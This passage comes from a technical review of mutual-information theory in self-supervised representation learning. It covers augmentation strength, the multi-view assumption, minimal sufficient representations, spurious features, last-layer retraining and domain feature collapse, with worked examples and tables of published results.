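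Negative pairs and batch size also affect the learned representations. According to *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, the choices of views and negative pairs are both critical, but the InfoMin proposition does not cover negative pairs. *Contrastive Mutual Information Learning* (2025) finds that InfoNCE representations become more accurate with larger batches. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) traces this sensitivity to the ceiling on the mutual information estimate, which only a larger batch can raise, and a larger batch takes more compute.

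### Is strong augmentation still necessary?

Strong augmentation reduces the information the views share, which pushes the encoder to ignore features such as colour. It also increases the variety of the training images, as it does in supervised training. Tian and colleagues changed both at once in their ImageNet experiments.

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, separate the two effects. They use DINOv2, which trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network on another view of the same image. The teacher is a moving average of the student. DINOv2 is not contrastive and the InfoNCE bound does not apply to it, but it too rewards the encoder for keeping what the views share. They compare four ways of making views:

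- Original: random crops with random resizing, and separate random changes to colour and sharpness in each view.
- Shared: the same crops and changes, but with identical colour and sharpness changes in all views of an image.
- Crop and resize: no changes to colour or sharpness.
- Crop: no random resizing either.

"Original" and "Shared" offer the same variety of images, but the views have more in common under "Shared", since the colours in one view predict those in the other. By the InfoMin principle, "Original" should therefore work better. It was more accurate on ImageNet, but only by 1.3 points after training on ImageNet's standard set, 1.0 point with the larger ImageNet-22k, and 0.4 points with LVD-142M, which has 142 million images.

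Removing the colour and sharpness changes altogether had a much larger effect than sharing them when the training set was small. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of augmentation is the extra variety, and that invariance is secondary. The results after training on LVD-142M are close for all four settings:

| Views | ImageNet accuracy | iNaturalist accuracy | ADE20k segmentation score |
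| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.4% | 73.6% | 45.6 |
| Shared | 84.0% | 73.6% | 44.8 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5% | 71.1% | 44.4 |
| Crop | 83.4% | 71.4% | 43.5 |

On iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, sharing the changes across views did not lower the score, while removing them lowered it by 2.5 points. This is what one would expect if variety matters more than invariance. The result also shows that a gap of about two points can remain on some tasks even with 142 million images. On ImageNet, the gap grew with the size of the network, from 0.6 points for the two smallest networks to 1.5 for the largest.

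These results depend on careful tuning. With settings optimised for the larger datasets, removing colour and sharpness changes when training on ImageNet's standard set lowered accuracy by 29.1 points. Earlier studies had found drops of 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 for a related method called BYOL. Some of the apparent need for strong augmentation may therefore have come from small datasets and from settings that suited augmented images.

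The finding does not refute InfoMin. Large datasets make the hand-designed colour and sharpness changes nearly optional, but not the use of views that share only part of the image. Even the "Crop" setting uses views that differ a great deal, since the smaller crops cover only about 15% of the image. DINOv2 also hides parts of the image from the student during training. Without this masking, the ImageNet gap between "Original" and "Crop" grew from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

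Later work is consistent with this. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026), reducing augmentation lowered average accuracy from 92.51% to 89.10% for a model trained on 750,000 satellite images. Training presented 100 million images, repeating each one about 130 times, and variety should matter most under such repetition. Strong augmentation also remains common. *Growing to See* (2026) follows the public recipe for training DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on ImageNet. That recipe still includes colour changes, conversion to grey, blur and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels.

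The predicted peak at an intermediate strength also appears in a different kind of training. *Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to match a teacher that sees a different version of the same image. When both saw identical versions, the average score was 65.21%, slightly below the initial model's. Lowering the resolution raised it to 75.65% at the best strength, compared with 75.25% for a weaker reduction and 75.05% for a stronger one. Other kinds of augmentation showed the same rise and fall. Augmentation raised the score by about ten points, while varying the strength of the resolution reduction changed it by about half a point.

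Which augmentations help depends on the images and the task. *Stronger is not better* (Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo, 2025) finds that the usual strong augmentations do not always improve medical image segmentation, and that other augmentations work better. Moutakanni and colleagues tested their ImageNet-22k models on kinds of images absent from training. Using only crops raised the score on a set of chest X-rays from 80.0 to 82.5, and accuracy on satellite images of fire risk from 59.0% to 60.9%.

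Their results for specific objects were mixed. With crops only, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 80.3% to 85.1%, but accuracy on company logos fell from 80.1% to 76.9%. Removing only the colour and sharpness changes lowered accuracy on the signs to 76.3%, and the improvement appeared only when random resizing was removed too. Preserving colour therefore doesn't explain the improvement by itself, even though colour is part of a traffic sign's meaning.

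## Tasks that need information the views do not share

InfoMin assumes that the designer knows the task. But people often train an encoder without labels to use it later for tasks they have not yet chosen. They cannot check whether each view contains what those tasks need, so any method that discards information must rely on an assumption about them.

### The multi-view assumption

Let T be the label of a later task. Under the multi-view assumption, one view adds nothing about T to what the other view already provides. Federici and colleagues call two views mutually redundant for T if

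I(v1;T|v2) = 0 and I(v2;T|v1) = 0.

Two photographs of an object from different angles meet this condition if the object is clearly recognisable in both. Tsai and colleagues use an approximate version, I(v1;T|v2) ≤ ε for some small ε.

The assumption compares the views with each other, not with the original input. For example, two identical grey copies of a colour photograph are mutually redundant for every task, including naming a car's colour, even though neither copy shows that colour. InfoMin's constraint is stricter because it requires each view to keep all the input's information about the task. Federici and colleagues satisfy it by using only augmentations that do not affect label information.

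A short derivation shows why the assumption makes it safe to discard information. Suppose Z₁ is sufficient for v2, so that I(v1;v2|Z₁) = 0. The encoder then loses I(v1;T|Z₁) bits of v1's information about the task, and

I(v1;T|Z₁) ≤ I(v1;T,v2|Z₁) = I(v1;v2|Z₁) + I(v1;T|v2,Z₁) ≤ I(v1;T|v2).

The last step holds because I(v1;v2|Z₁) = 0 and the encoder computes Z₁ from v1. The loss is therefore at most ε, as Tsai and colleagues prove, and Federici and colleagues prove that it is zero if the views are mutually redundant. Both results hold for every sufficient encoder, including a minimal one.

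Federici and colleagues build a training method on this result, the multi-view information bottleneck. For the first view, it minimises

I(v1;Z₁|v2) − λ I(v2;Z₁).

This is Fischer's conditional objective with the second view in place of the label. To make it trainable, they combine the objectives for both views into the loss

−I(Z₁;Z₂) + β D_SKL,

where D_SKL is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the encoders' output distributions for a matching pair. An estimator such as InfoNCE handles the first term. If both encoders give the same distribution for every matching pair, Z₁ cannot contain anything that is only in v1.

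The method becomes InfoMax when the two views are identical, since there is nothing it can safely discard. When the views share only label information, it becomes the supervised bottleneck, but without needing labels. In all other cases, discarding what the views do not share is safe only if the task does not need it. Tsai and colleagues give examples where this assumption fails, such as adding so much noise to an image that it hides the object, or masking so many words in a sentence that the masked and unmasked words contain different information about the task.

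### What a minimal representation misses

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* that when later tasks are diverse, it is unrealistic to assume the views share all the information those tasks need. Their example is a video and its soundtrack. Both may identify a speaker, but the sound does not reveal an object's position in the picture. A minimal encoder trained to match video with sound discards the position, which a later object-tracking task needs.

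Their main theorem compares a minimal sufficient encoder, Z_min, with any other sufficient encoder, Z_suf:

1. I(v1;T) = I(Z_min;T) + I(v1;T|v2)
2. I(Z_suf;T) = I(Z_min;T) + I(Z_suf;T|v2)
3. I(v1;T) ≥ I(Z_suf;T) ≥ I(Z_min;T)

The minimal encoder loses exactly the task information that v1 has and v2 lacks (line 1). Another sufficient encoder's advantage over the minimal one equals the amount of this information it keeps (line 2). Every sufficient encoder therefore has at most as much task information as v1 and at least as much as the minimal encoder (line 3).

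In the running example, let v1 contain η(X) and the first eight random bits, and let v2 contain η(X) and the last eight. These views are optimal for the label Y. Suppose the label T of a later task is the first random bit. Since v1 contains this bit and v2 has no information about it, I(v1;T|v2) is 1 bit. The minimal encoder keeps only η(X), so a head on top of it can only guess T. An encoder that keeps all of v1 is also sufficient for v2, and a head on top of it can predict T perfectly.

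To prove the theorem, Wang and colleagues split an encoder's information about the task with the chain rule:

I(Z₁;T) = I(Z₁;v2) − I(Z₁;v2|T) + I(Z₁;T|v2).

They argue that the first two terms together have the same value for v1 and for every sufficient encoder, so only the last term differs. The last term equals I(v1;T|v2) for the full view. It is zero for the minimal encoder because they assume that this encoder keeps nothing about v1 beyond what v2 provides, that is, I(Z_min;v1|v2) = 0.

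However, neither step holds in general. The assumption about the minimal encoder is the earlier independence test with v2 as the label, and it usually fails when v2 gives only noisy information about what the views share. The claim about the first two terms fails when the task depends on a combination of the views. Suppose T records whether the first and last random bits differ. Then v1 alone has no information about T, so an encoder of v1 can't lose any. But I(v1;T|v2) is 1 bit, because v1 determines T once v2 is known, so line 1 would read 0 = 0 + 1.

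The chain rule gives a corrected formula for any sufficient encoder:

I(v1;T) − I(Z₁;T) = I(v1;T|v2) − I(Z₁;T|v2) − I(v1;v2|Z₁,T).

The last two terms are never negative, so a sufficient encoder can lose at most I(v1;T|v2). A minimal encoder loses exactly this amount when both terms are zero, as in the task of predicting the first random bit. Tsai and colleagues assume that this same quantity is at most ε. The practical disagreement is therefore about how large I(v1;T|v2) is for the tasks people care about.

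A representation can lose information about a label without making classification any worse, as the earlier example with five confidence levels showed. Wang and colleagues derive a higher upper bound on the classification error for the minimal encoder, but this does not prove that its error is higher.

### Keeping more of each view

Wang and colleagues propose adding terms to the contrastive objective that reward each representation for keeping more information about its own view. The encoders then maximise

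I(Z₁;Z₂) + λ₁ I(Z₁;v1) + λ₂ I(Z₂;v2).

Because the later task is unknown, the new terms cannot select the information relevant to it, but some of what they preserve may be useful. One version trains a decoder to reconstruct the view from its representation. The other adds a fixed amount of noise to the representation and pushes the representations of different inputs apart, which raises the entropy of Z and therefore I(Z;v).

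They tested both versions with SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins, a method that correlates matching features of the two views and decorrelates different ones. The table gives the accuracy of a linear head on encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Textures | Flowers | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 85.8% | 29.5% | 42.8% | 92.4% |
| SimCLR with reconstruction | 85.8% | 33.7% | 54.2% | 95.8% |
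| SimCLR with spreading | 85.5% | 34.5% | 54.1% | 95.0% |
| BYOL | 85.6% | 31.2% | 40.9% | 92.2% |
| BYOL with reconstruction | 85.8% | 34.7% | 48.8% | 94.2% |
| BYOL with spreading | 85.3% | 34.0% | 54.1% | 95.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 86.9% | 28.6% | 35.9% | 88.5% |
| Barlow Twins with reconstruction | 86.9% | 29.0% | 38.9% | 90.9% |
| Barlow Twins with spreading | 86.4% | 29.5% | 41.4% | 92.8% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than half a percentage point, while accuracy on the other three datasets rose in every case, by up to 13.2 points. The theory predicts this if the views share most of the information needed to classify CIFAR-10 images but less of what the other tasks need. The gains were smaller when SimCLR was trained on ImageNet, with reconstruction raising accuracy from 93.5% to 94.5% on flowers and from 61.0% to 61.6% on ImageNet.

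These results do not establish that the extra information caused the gains. Wang and colleagues assumed that a larger λ raises I(Z;v) but did not measure it. Pushing representations apart may also make existing information easier for a linear head to use. *To Compress or Not to Compress* cites earlier evidence that the success of InfoMax methods depends more on the architecture and estimator than on the objective, which any invertible encoder maximises.

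The opposite intervention, penalising information that the views do not share, had little effect. When Wang and colleagues added the penalty of Federici and colleagues to SimCLR, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.4 points, and the penalty of Tsai and colleagues raised it by 0.1 points. Changes on the other datasets were also small. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary contrastive training already produces a nearly minimal representation. However, they chose the strength of each penalty by accuracy on CIFAR-10, which may have favoured penalties too weak to remove much of this information.

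Results from longer training provide some support for their conclusion. As SimCLR trained for more epochs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose but its average accuracy on the other datasets fell. Training with labels can cause a similar problem, since a representation that is minimal for one set of labels may lack information that another task needs. Adding the spreading term to a network trained on CIFAR-10 labels raised its accuracy on flowers from 46.1% to 53.2% and barely changed its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

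### Learning shared and unique information separately

The extra terms of Wang and colleagues reward any information about a view, relevant or not. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, try to keep only the relevant part. They split the information that two views jointly have about a task into three terms:

I(v1,v2;T) = [I(v1;v2) − I(v1;v2|T)] + I(v1;T|v2) + I(v2;T|v1).

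The term in brackets represents task information that the views share, and the other two terms represent information unique to each view. The method learns separate representations for shared and unique information. It uses InfoNCE as a lower bound on the information to increase, and a related upper bound on the information to remove.

Computing these terms requires T, which is unavailable without labels. Liang and colleagues replace it with augmented copies of the views, chosen so that the copies and the originals share only task information. This method still has a form of InfoMin's requirement, because the designer must know which changes leave the task information intact. In one of their examples, a caption compares a car's speed to a cheetah's. Cropping the picture might remove the highway, which suggests speed, so they only flip the picture.

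On five datasets of videos and medical records, SimCLR averaged 57.5% accuracy and the factorised method without labels averaged 62.3%. A simpler method that learns separate shared and unique representations averaged 60.6%. With labels in place of augmentations, the factorised method reached 71.6%, so knowing the task helped more than separating shared from unique information without knowing the task. On a sixth dataset, which pairs images with figurative captions, the factorised method without labels only tied with a simpler combination of contrastive losses, at 95.2%.

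The three-way split also has trouble with tasks that depend on a combination of views. When T records whether the first and last random bits differ, the views jointly have 1 bit of information about T, but the two "unique" terms are 1 bit each. The "shared" term must therefore be −1 bit, but an amount of information cannot be negative. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information that appears only in a combination of views. *HRIL* (2026) proves that, in a model with separate shared, unique and synergistic factors, a gap remains even after a method has recovered all the shared and unique factors. The method in *InfMasking* (2026) tries to capture synergy by matching the combined representations of complete inputs with those of partly masked inputs.

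Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning*, extend the separation to more than two views. They extract what all the views have in common, using the Gács–Körner common information, and learn a compressed unique representation for each view, with penalties that discourage overlap between these representations. They prove that the combined representation is sufficient for the task, but their method needs the task's labels during training. It removes the multi-view assumption but does not solve the problem of unknown tasks.

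### Using semantic content in place of the task

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2025) keep the multi-view assumption and discard even more information. In *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, they train encoders on unlabelled images in several styles, then test classifiers on a style absent from training. They start from Tsai and colleagues' result that even a minimal encoder keeps I(v1;v2|T) bits that the task does not need. For example, when two views share a style, the encoder keeps information about that style.

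Pan and colleagues assume that later tasks depend only on semantic content, meaning what an image depicts rather than how it depicts it. Their network splits each representation into a semantic part and a variation part, and trains them with three losses:

- The usual InfoNCE loss makes the full representations capture what the views share.
- A second contrastive loss matches the semantic parts of the two views and treats the variation parts as wrong answers.
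- A reconstruction loss rebuilds each view from the other view's semantic part and its own variation part.

The variation part can then hold the style, so the semantic part does not have to.

They tested the method on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, leaving out one style at a time. With 10% of the labels, average accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 62.9% for the best earlier method. InfoNCE alone reached 64.8% with their views, which alter an image's style by mixing in frequency information from another image. So the choice of views and the other training settings account for part of the lead, and the two added losses account for the rest.

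Pan and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They show that removing irrelevant information lowers an upper bound on the classification error. But the bound never falls below 1 − exp(−H(T)), and even a representation that ignores the input can achieve an error no higher than that. A perfect classification head can also ignore irrelevant information, so removing it cannot lower the best achievable error. Any benefit must come from learning with limited data or from changes between training and testing.

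The method depends on style being irrelevant. If a later task were to distinguish sketches from photographs, the semantic part would lack the style information needed for that task. Pan and colleagues also expect less benefit when the differences between domains are subtle. *MEASURE* (2025) likewise applies minimal sufficient representations to sleep staging, where the task is known and a model must work across domains.

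### Minimise or maximise when the task is unknown?

Under the multi-view assumption, an encoder should reduce I(Z₁;v1) as much as possible while staying sufficient for v2. *To Compress or Not to Compress* argues that if the assumption fails, the encoder should increase I(Z₁;v1) instead, because it cannot separate relevant unshared information from irrelevant unshared information. The review also considers the assumption less suitable for base models, which have to support many different tasks.

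Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Learning with Conditional Information Flow Maximization*, recommend increasing the information a representation keeps about the input even when the task is known, because compression can remove necessary information by mistake. They use a separate penalty to remove harmful features. With the language model RoBERTa, the combined method raised the average classification score by 3.8% over ordinary training. This supports caution about compression in practice, but the task had labels, so the result does not show what to do without them.

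Keeping more information does not always help. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased λ, and they warn that irrelevant information may increase the number of labels a later task needs.

Defenders of InfoMin can reply that the principle was always relative to a task. Its constraint rules out a soundtrack as a view for object tracking, and Tian and colleagues conclude that the best views differ between tasks. Wang and colleagues cite this conclusion as a starting point for their analysis. Their objection therefore counts against using a minimal representation for tasks the designer did not consider when choosing the views, but it does not refute the InfoMin proposition.

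### Minimality for a family of tasks

One way to preserve the principle is to replace the single task with a family of tasks. For a family of noiseless tasks, *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) treats two inputs as equivalent if every task gives them the same answer. It defines the minimal representation as the one that records only which group of equivalent inputs an input belongs to. Any representation sufficient for the whole family must determine this group.

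Adding tasks can split these groups but never merge them. In the running example, predicting whether A is at least 4 requires 1 bit. Predicting its parity as well raises this to 2 bits, and predicting its exact value raises it to 3. If the family also includes predicting each random bit, the minimal representation has all 19 bits of the input. A representation sufficient for every possible task therefore cannot discard any of the input.

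A representation can be compressed if it only needs to support a smaller family of tasks. *To Compress or Not to Compress* describes a 2021 analysis in which Dubois and colleagues considered tasks whose answers do not change under a chosen set of augmentations. Their analysis gives the minimum number of bits needed to perform well on all such tasks. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts a representation sufficient for arbitrary tasks with one for tasks fixed in advance, which is smaller and requires less data, memory and computation.

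On CIFAR-100, Meng and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that also preserves distinctions needed for expected later tasks. In nine matched pairs of representations, performance on the original task differed by only 0.004 on average, but the second kind scored 0.17 higher on later tasks with few labels. In a separate comparison on new tasks that needed the same distinctions, the advantage was again 0.17 with few labels. With full supervision, it was only 0.02, which could be due to chance.

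They also show that keeping the information is not enough. Applying a different reversible transformation to each input's representation preserved all the information but lowered the score on later tasks from 0.41 to 0.02. Undoing the transformations restored the score. A head needs the representation to encode information consistently across inputs, which neither minimising nor maximising mutual information guarantees.

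For general-purpose pre-training, InfoMin therefore means choosing views that share what a stated family of tasks needs and as little else as possible. The principle does not determine which tasks belong in the family. A designer who randomly changes the colours of each view assumes that later tasks will not need colour. If the family includes every task, each view has to preserve the whole input, and InfoMin no longer conflicts with InfoMax.

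Discarding too much information is also harder to correct than keeping too much. No prediction head can recover what the encoder has discarded, whereas a head can learn to ignore excess information if it has enough labels. This favours keeping more when the later tasks are uncertain. But making the views share more is not always a safe way to do so. In Tian and colleagues' experiment with moving digits, a shared background displaced the digit from the representation. Reconstruction and separate representations for each view can keep more information without making the views more alike.

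## What minimality does to spurious features

A later task may need information that an encoder has discarded. A model can also fail when the task stays the same and the data change. A spurious feature S predicts the label in the training data through a relation that can change elsewhere, whereas a stable feature R has the same relation to the label in every environment. Kudo recalls a network that was meant to tell cows from camels by their shape but relied on the background, green for cows and brown for camels. He argues that compression makes models more reliable by encouraging them to ignore such features. Whether it does so depends on how S and R are related in the training data:

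- If S adds nothing about the label to what R provides, minimality removes S.
- If S and R always agree, minimality cannot choose between them.
- If S adds information to what R provides, a representation that is sufficient for log loss has to keep S.

### Features that minimality removes

Minimality removes nuisances, except those that affect how certain the label is. It can also remove a feature that predicts the label. Suppose an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow or a camel, and the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs. The background alone then has 0.714 bits of information about the label. But the posterior depends only on the shape, so the minimal representation is a single bit that records the animal. This bit still correlates with the background in the training data, but replacing the grass behind a cow with sand would not change it. Kudo calls features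 like the background "redundant".

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) describes one process that produces such data. The stable feature R determines the label Y, and R and the environment together determine S. This gives Y ⊥ S | R, so S adds no information about Y once R is known. However, the guarantee holds only if the input shows R clearly. If blur hides part of an animal's shape, the background helps identify the animal, and a sufficient representation has to use it.

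### Features that always agree in training

Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. One encoder outputs 0 for a cow's shape and 1 for a camel's, and another outputs 0 for a grass background and 1 for sand. They give the same output for every training photograph, so the joint distribution of X, Y and Z is the same for both, as are I(X;Z), I(Z;Y) and any other quantity computed from that distribution. The encoders differ only on photographs that the training distribution never produces, such as a cow on sand, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help tell them apart.

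Data from several environments can help, but only if the spurious features behave differently across them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if these features behave alike in every environment, identifying the stable part of the input can be impossible even with unlimited data. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Without such data, the choice between shape and background depends on the network's architecture, the training algorithm or the designer's knowledge.

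### Spurious features that add information

Coloured handwritten digits provide a worked example of the remaining case. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The digit's shape, which is the stable feature, matches the label 75% of the time, and its colour, which is the spurious feature, matches 90% of the time. Shape and colour are independent given the label.

A spurious feature can predict the label better than a stable one. Halder and colleagues consider data in which the stable feature influences the label and the label influences the spurious feature, S. They prove that S can have more information about the label than the stable feature does if the second link is less noisy than the first.

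Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each combination of shape and colour. When both indicate 1, for example, the probability that Y = 1 is (0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.964.

| Shape indicates | Colour indicates | Share of digits | Probability that Y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 0.964 |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 0.036 |

The four probabilities are all different, so a representation that is sufficient for log loss has to determine both the shape and the colour. The minimal one has H(η(X)) = 1.88 bits of information about the input and 0.601 bits about the label. Dropping colour would lose 0.412 of those 0.601 bits, while dropping shape would lose 0.070. A designer who can keep only one feature and wants the most information about the label would therefore keep colour, the spurious one.

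Classification requires even less information. The probability that Y = 1 exceeds one half exactly when the colour indicates 1, so the best prediction follows colour even when shape disagrees. The minimal representation for classification therefore discards shape, the stable feature, and keeps only the spurious colour. It takes 1 bit and gives 90% accuracy.

Suppose the colours then become random, but the shape still matches the label 75% of the time. The table compares the best predictors from the training data before and after this change. Log loss is in bits.

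| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with random colours | Log loss in training | Log loss with random colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 90% | 50% | 0.469 | 1.737 |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Both | 90% | 50% | 0.399 | 1.422 |

The predictor that uses both features has the lowest log loss in training, but after the change it does worse than always forecasting 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. Keeping the stable feature does not prevent this if the model's head still relies on colour.

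Keeping both features makes the model repairable. A new head fitted to randomly coloured digits can reach 75% accuracy from the representation that contains both features, but no head can do better than 50% from colour alone. Whether a linear head can reach 75% depends on the format of the representation. If shape and colour are separate coordinates, it can ignore the colour. If the representation is the single number η, its four values alternate between the two shapes, as the first table shows, so the best single threshold gives 62.5%, even though η has the same information as the two coordinates.

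A designer who wants to remove colour and keep shape therefore needs information beyond the training distribution of inputs and labels, such as data from several environments or labels for the spurious feature.

### Stable features that the head ignores

A trained network could in principle resemble either representation of the coloured digits. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks often keep the stable feature even when their predictions depend heavily on the spurious one.

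Kirichenko and colleagues' datasets included Waterbirds, which places pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. The usual measure of robustness is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background. A normally trained network scored 73.8%, but the same network scored 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 94% on grey, up from 38.4% on the original test images.

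They then froze the encoders, discarded the heads and trained new linear heads on small datasets in which every group was equally common, a method called last-layer retraining.

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
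| MultiNLI, relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxicity of comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The new heads could only use what the encoders had kept, so the encoders must have kept much of the stable information. Along with the improvement, average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on data like the training set.

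These encoders had been pre-trained on large general datasets, which may have supplied the stable features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and a harder bottom image was the stable one. When the two always agreed in the training data, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear classifier on the frozen features could still identify the bottom image accurately if it was a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the two agreed 95% or 99% of the time, the classifier was accurate for all three kinds of image.

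Earlier researchers found that retraining helped even when the new head's training data seemed as unbalanced as the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of groups in both training stages and found significant gains only when the data in the second stage was better balanced. They attribute most of the earlier gains to procedures that improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. Balance matters in the coloured digits example because a new head fitted to more digits whose colour predicts the label 90% of the time would learn to follow colour again.

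The head can also add its own bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear head favours directions in which the representation varies a lot. This happens because training penalises large weights, and a high-variance feature needs only a small weight to change the output. Whitening rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without using background labels. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature.

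Other information is lost before it reaches the head. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that stable and spurious features are easier to separate before an image network averages its features over all positions. It replaces this averaging step and finds that retraining at that point makes the network more robust.

### The preference for simple features

The failure with cars and trucks is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features over complex ones. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with the same kind of images. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), their networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the car or truck had no effect. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this. The 2026 paper shows, however, that the highest-ranked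 components of trained networks do respond to the car or truck. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that the 2020 work also found that simplicity bias can harm accuracy on ordinary test data, because a network may prefer a simple feature that is less predictive.

Simplicity bias differs from minimality because I(X;Z) does not measure how complicated a function is needed to compute Z. In the digit example, shape and colour each take 1 bit to record, so I(X;Z) is the same whichever one Z records, even though recognising a shape requires a more complicated function than recognising a colour.

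Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure this other cost with the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total

(bits needed to describe the model) + N × (average log loss in bits),

where N is the number of training examples. The first term does not depend on N, so simple models win on small datasets and more predictive ones win on large datasets. In the digit example, adding shape to a model that uses only colour saves 0.070 bits per example. If the larger model took 7,000 more bits to describe, it would be the better choice only beyond 100,000 examples.

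Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits that also carried a watermark, a small pattern that depended on the environment. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape as the data grew. In another, the watermarks were highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. These networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data. The theory closely predicted the dataset sizes at which networks switched (correlation 0.976).

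More training data can therefore stop a model from relying on a simple shortcut, but not from relying on a spurious feature that adds information about the label. With unlimited data, the most predictive model of the coloured digits still uses colour. Simplicity bias can help when the unstable features are the complicated ones.

The spurious feature may also have an advantage early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simple model in which each feature has a strength. The network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the stable one if the spurious feature's strength multiplied by 2q − 1 exceeds the stable feature's strength, where q is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger.

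### Domain feature collapse

Removing a nuisance can also cause problems when a deployed classifier receives an image that belongs to none of its classes, which it should flag instead of guessing. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies this for networks trained on a single domain (one kind of image, such as slides of colon tissue). When all the training images are tissue slides, knowing that an image is a tissue slide does not help to classify it, but it would help to reject a photograph of a street.

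Their theorem divides the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which identify the kind of image and are independent of the class features. It states that if a deterministic representation is sufficient for the label and minimises the bottleneck objective, it has zero mutual information with the domain features. This is a special case of Achille and Soatto's result for noiseless labels, with the domain features as the nuisance.

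Yang and colleagues conclude that training on one domain inevitably leads to poor detection of other domains. The theorem does not establish this, because it concerns the training distribution and detection takes place outside it. Minimality allows the encoder to ignore the domain but does not require it to. For example, an encoder could output the class of every tissue slide and a special value for any other kind of image. It would match a minimal representation on the training data and still detect that a street photograph comes from another domain.

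The experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, playing cards and plant leaves. In each, Yang and colleagues withheld a third of the classes to serve as unfamiliar images from the same domain. Unfamiliar images from other domains included handwritten digits, street numbers and chest X-rays. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The figures are averages over ten datasets.

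| Network | Detection method | Unfamiliar classes, same domain | Other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Distance to nearest training images | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Distance to nearest training images | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | Distance to nearest training images | 79.7% | 0.9% |
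| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 with domain filter | Distance to nearest training images | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The two DINOv2 rows are the best evidence for the collapse. With the same detection method, fine-tuning on one domain raised the false-positive rate for other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%, but improved detection of unfamiliar classes within that domain.

But the loss is often far from complete. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, performed much better than the class probabilities of the same ResNet-50 networks. On images of kidney tissue, it lowered the rate for other domains from 76.6% to 3.8%. The networks' features must have retained a lot of information about the domain that was not apparent from the class probabilities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this information directly, and that a detector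 can perform poorly even when the information is present.

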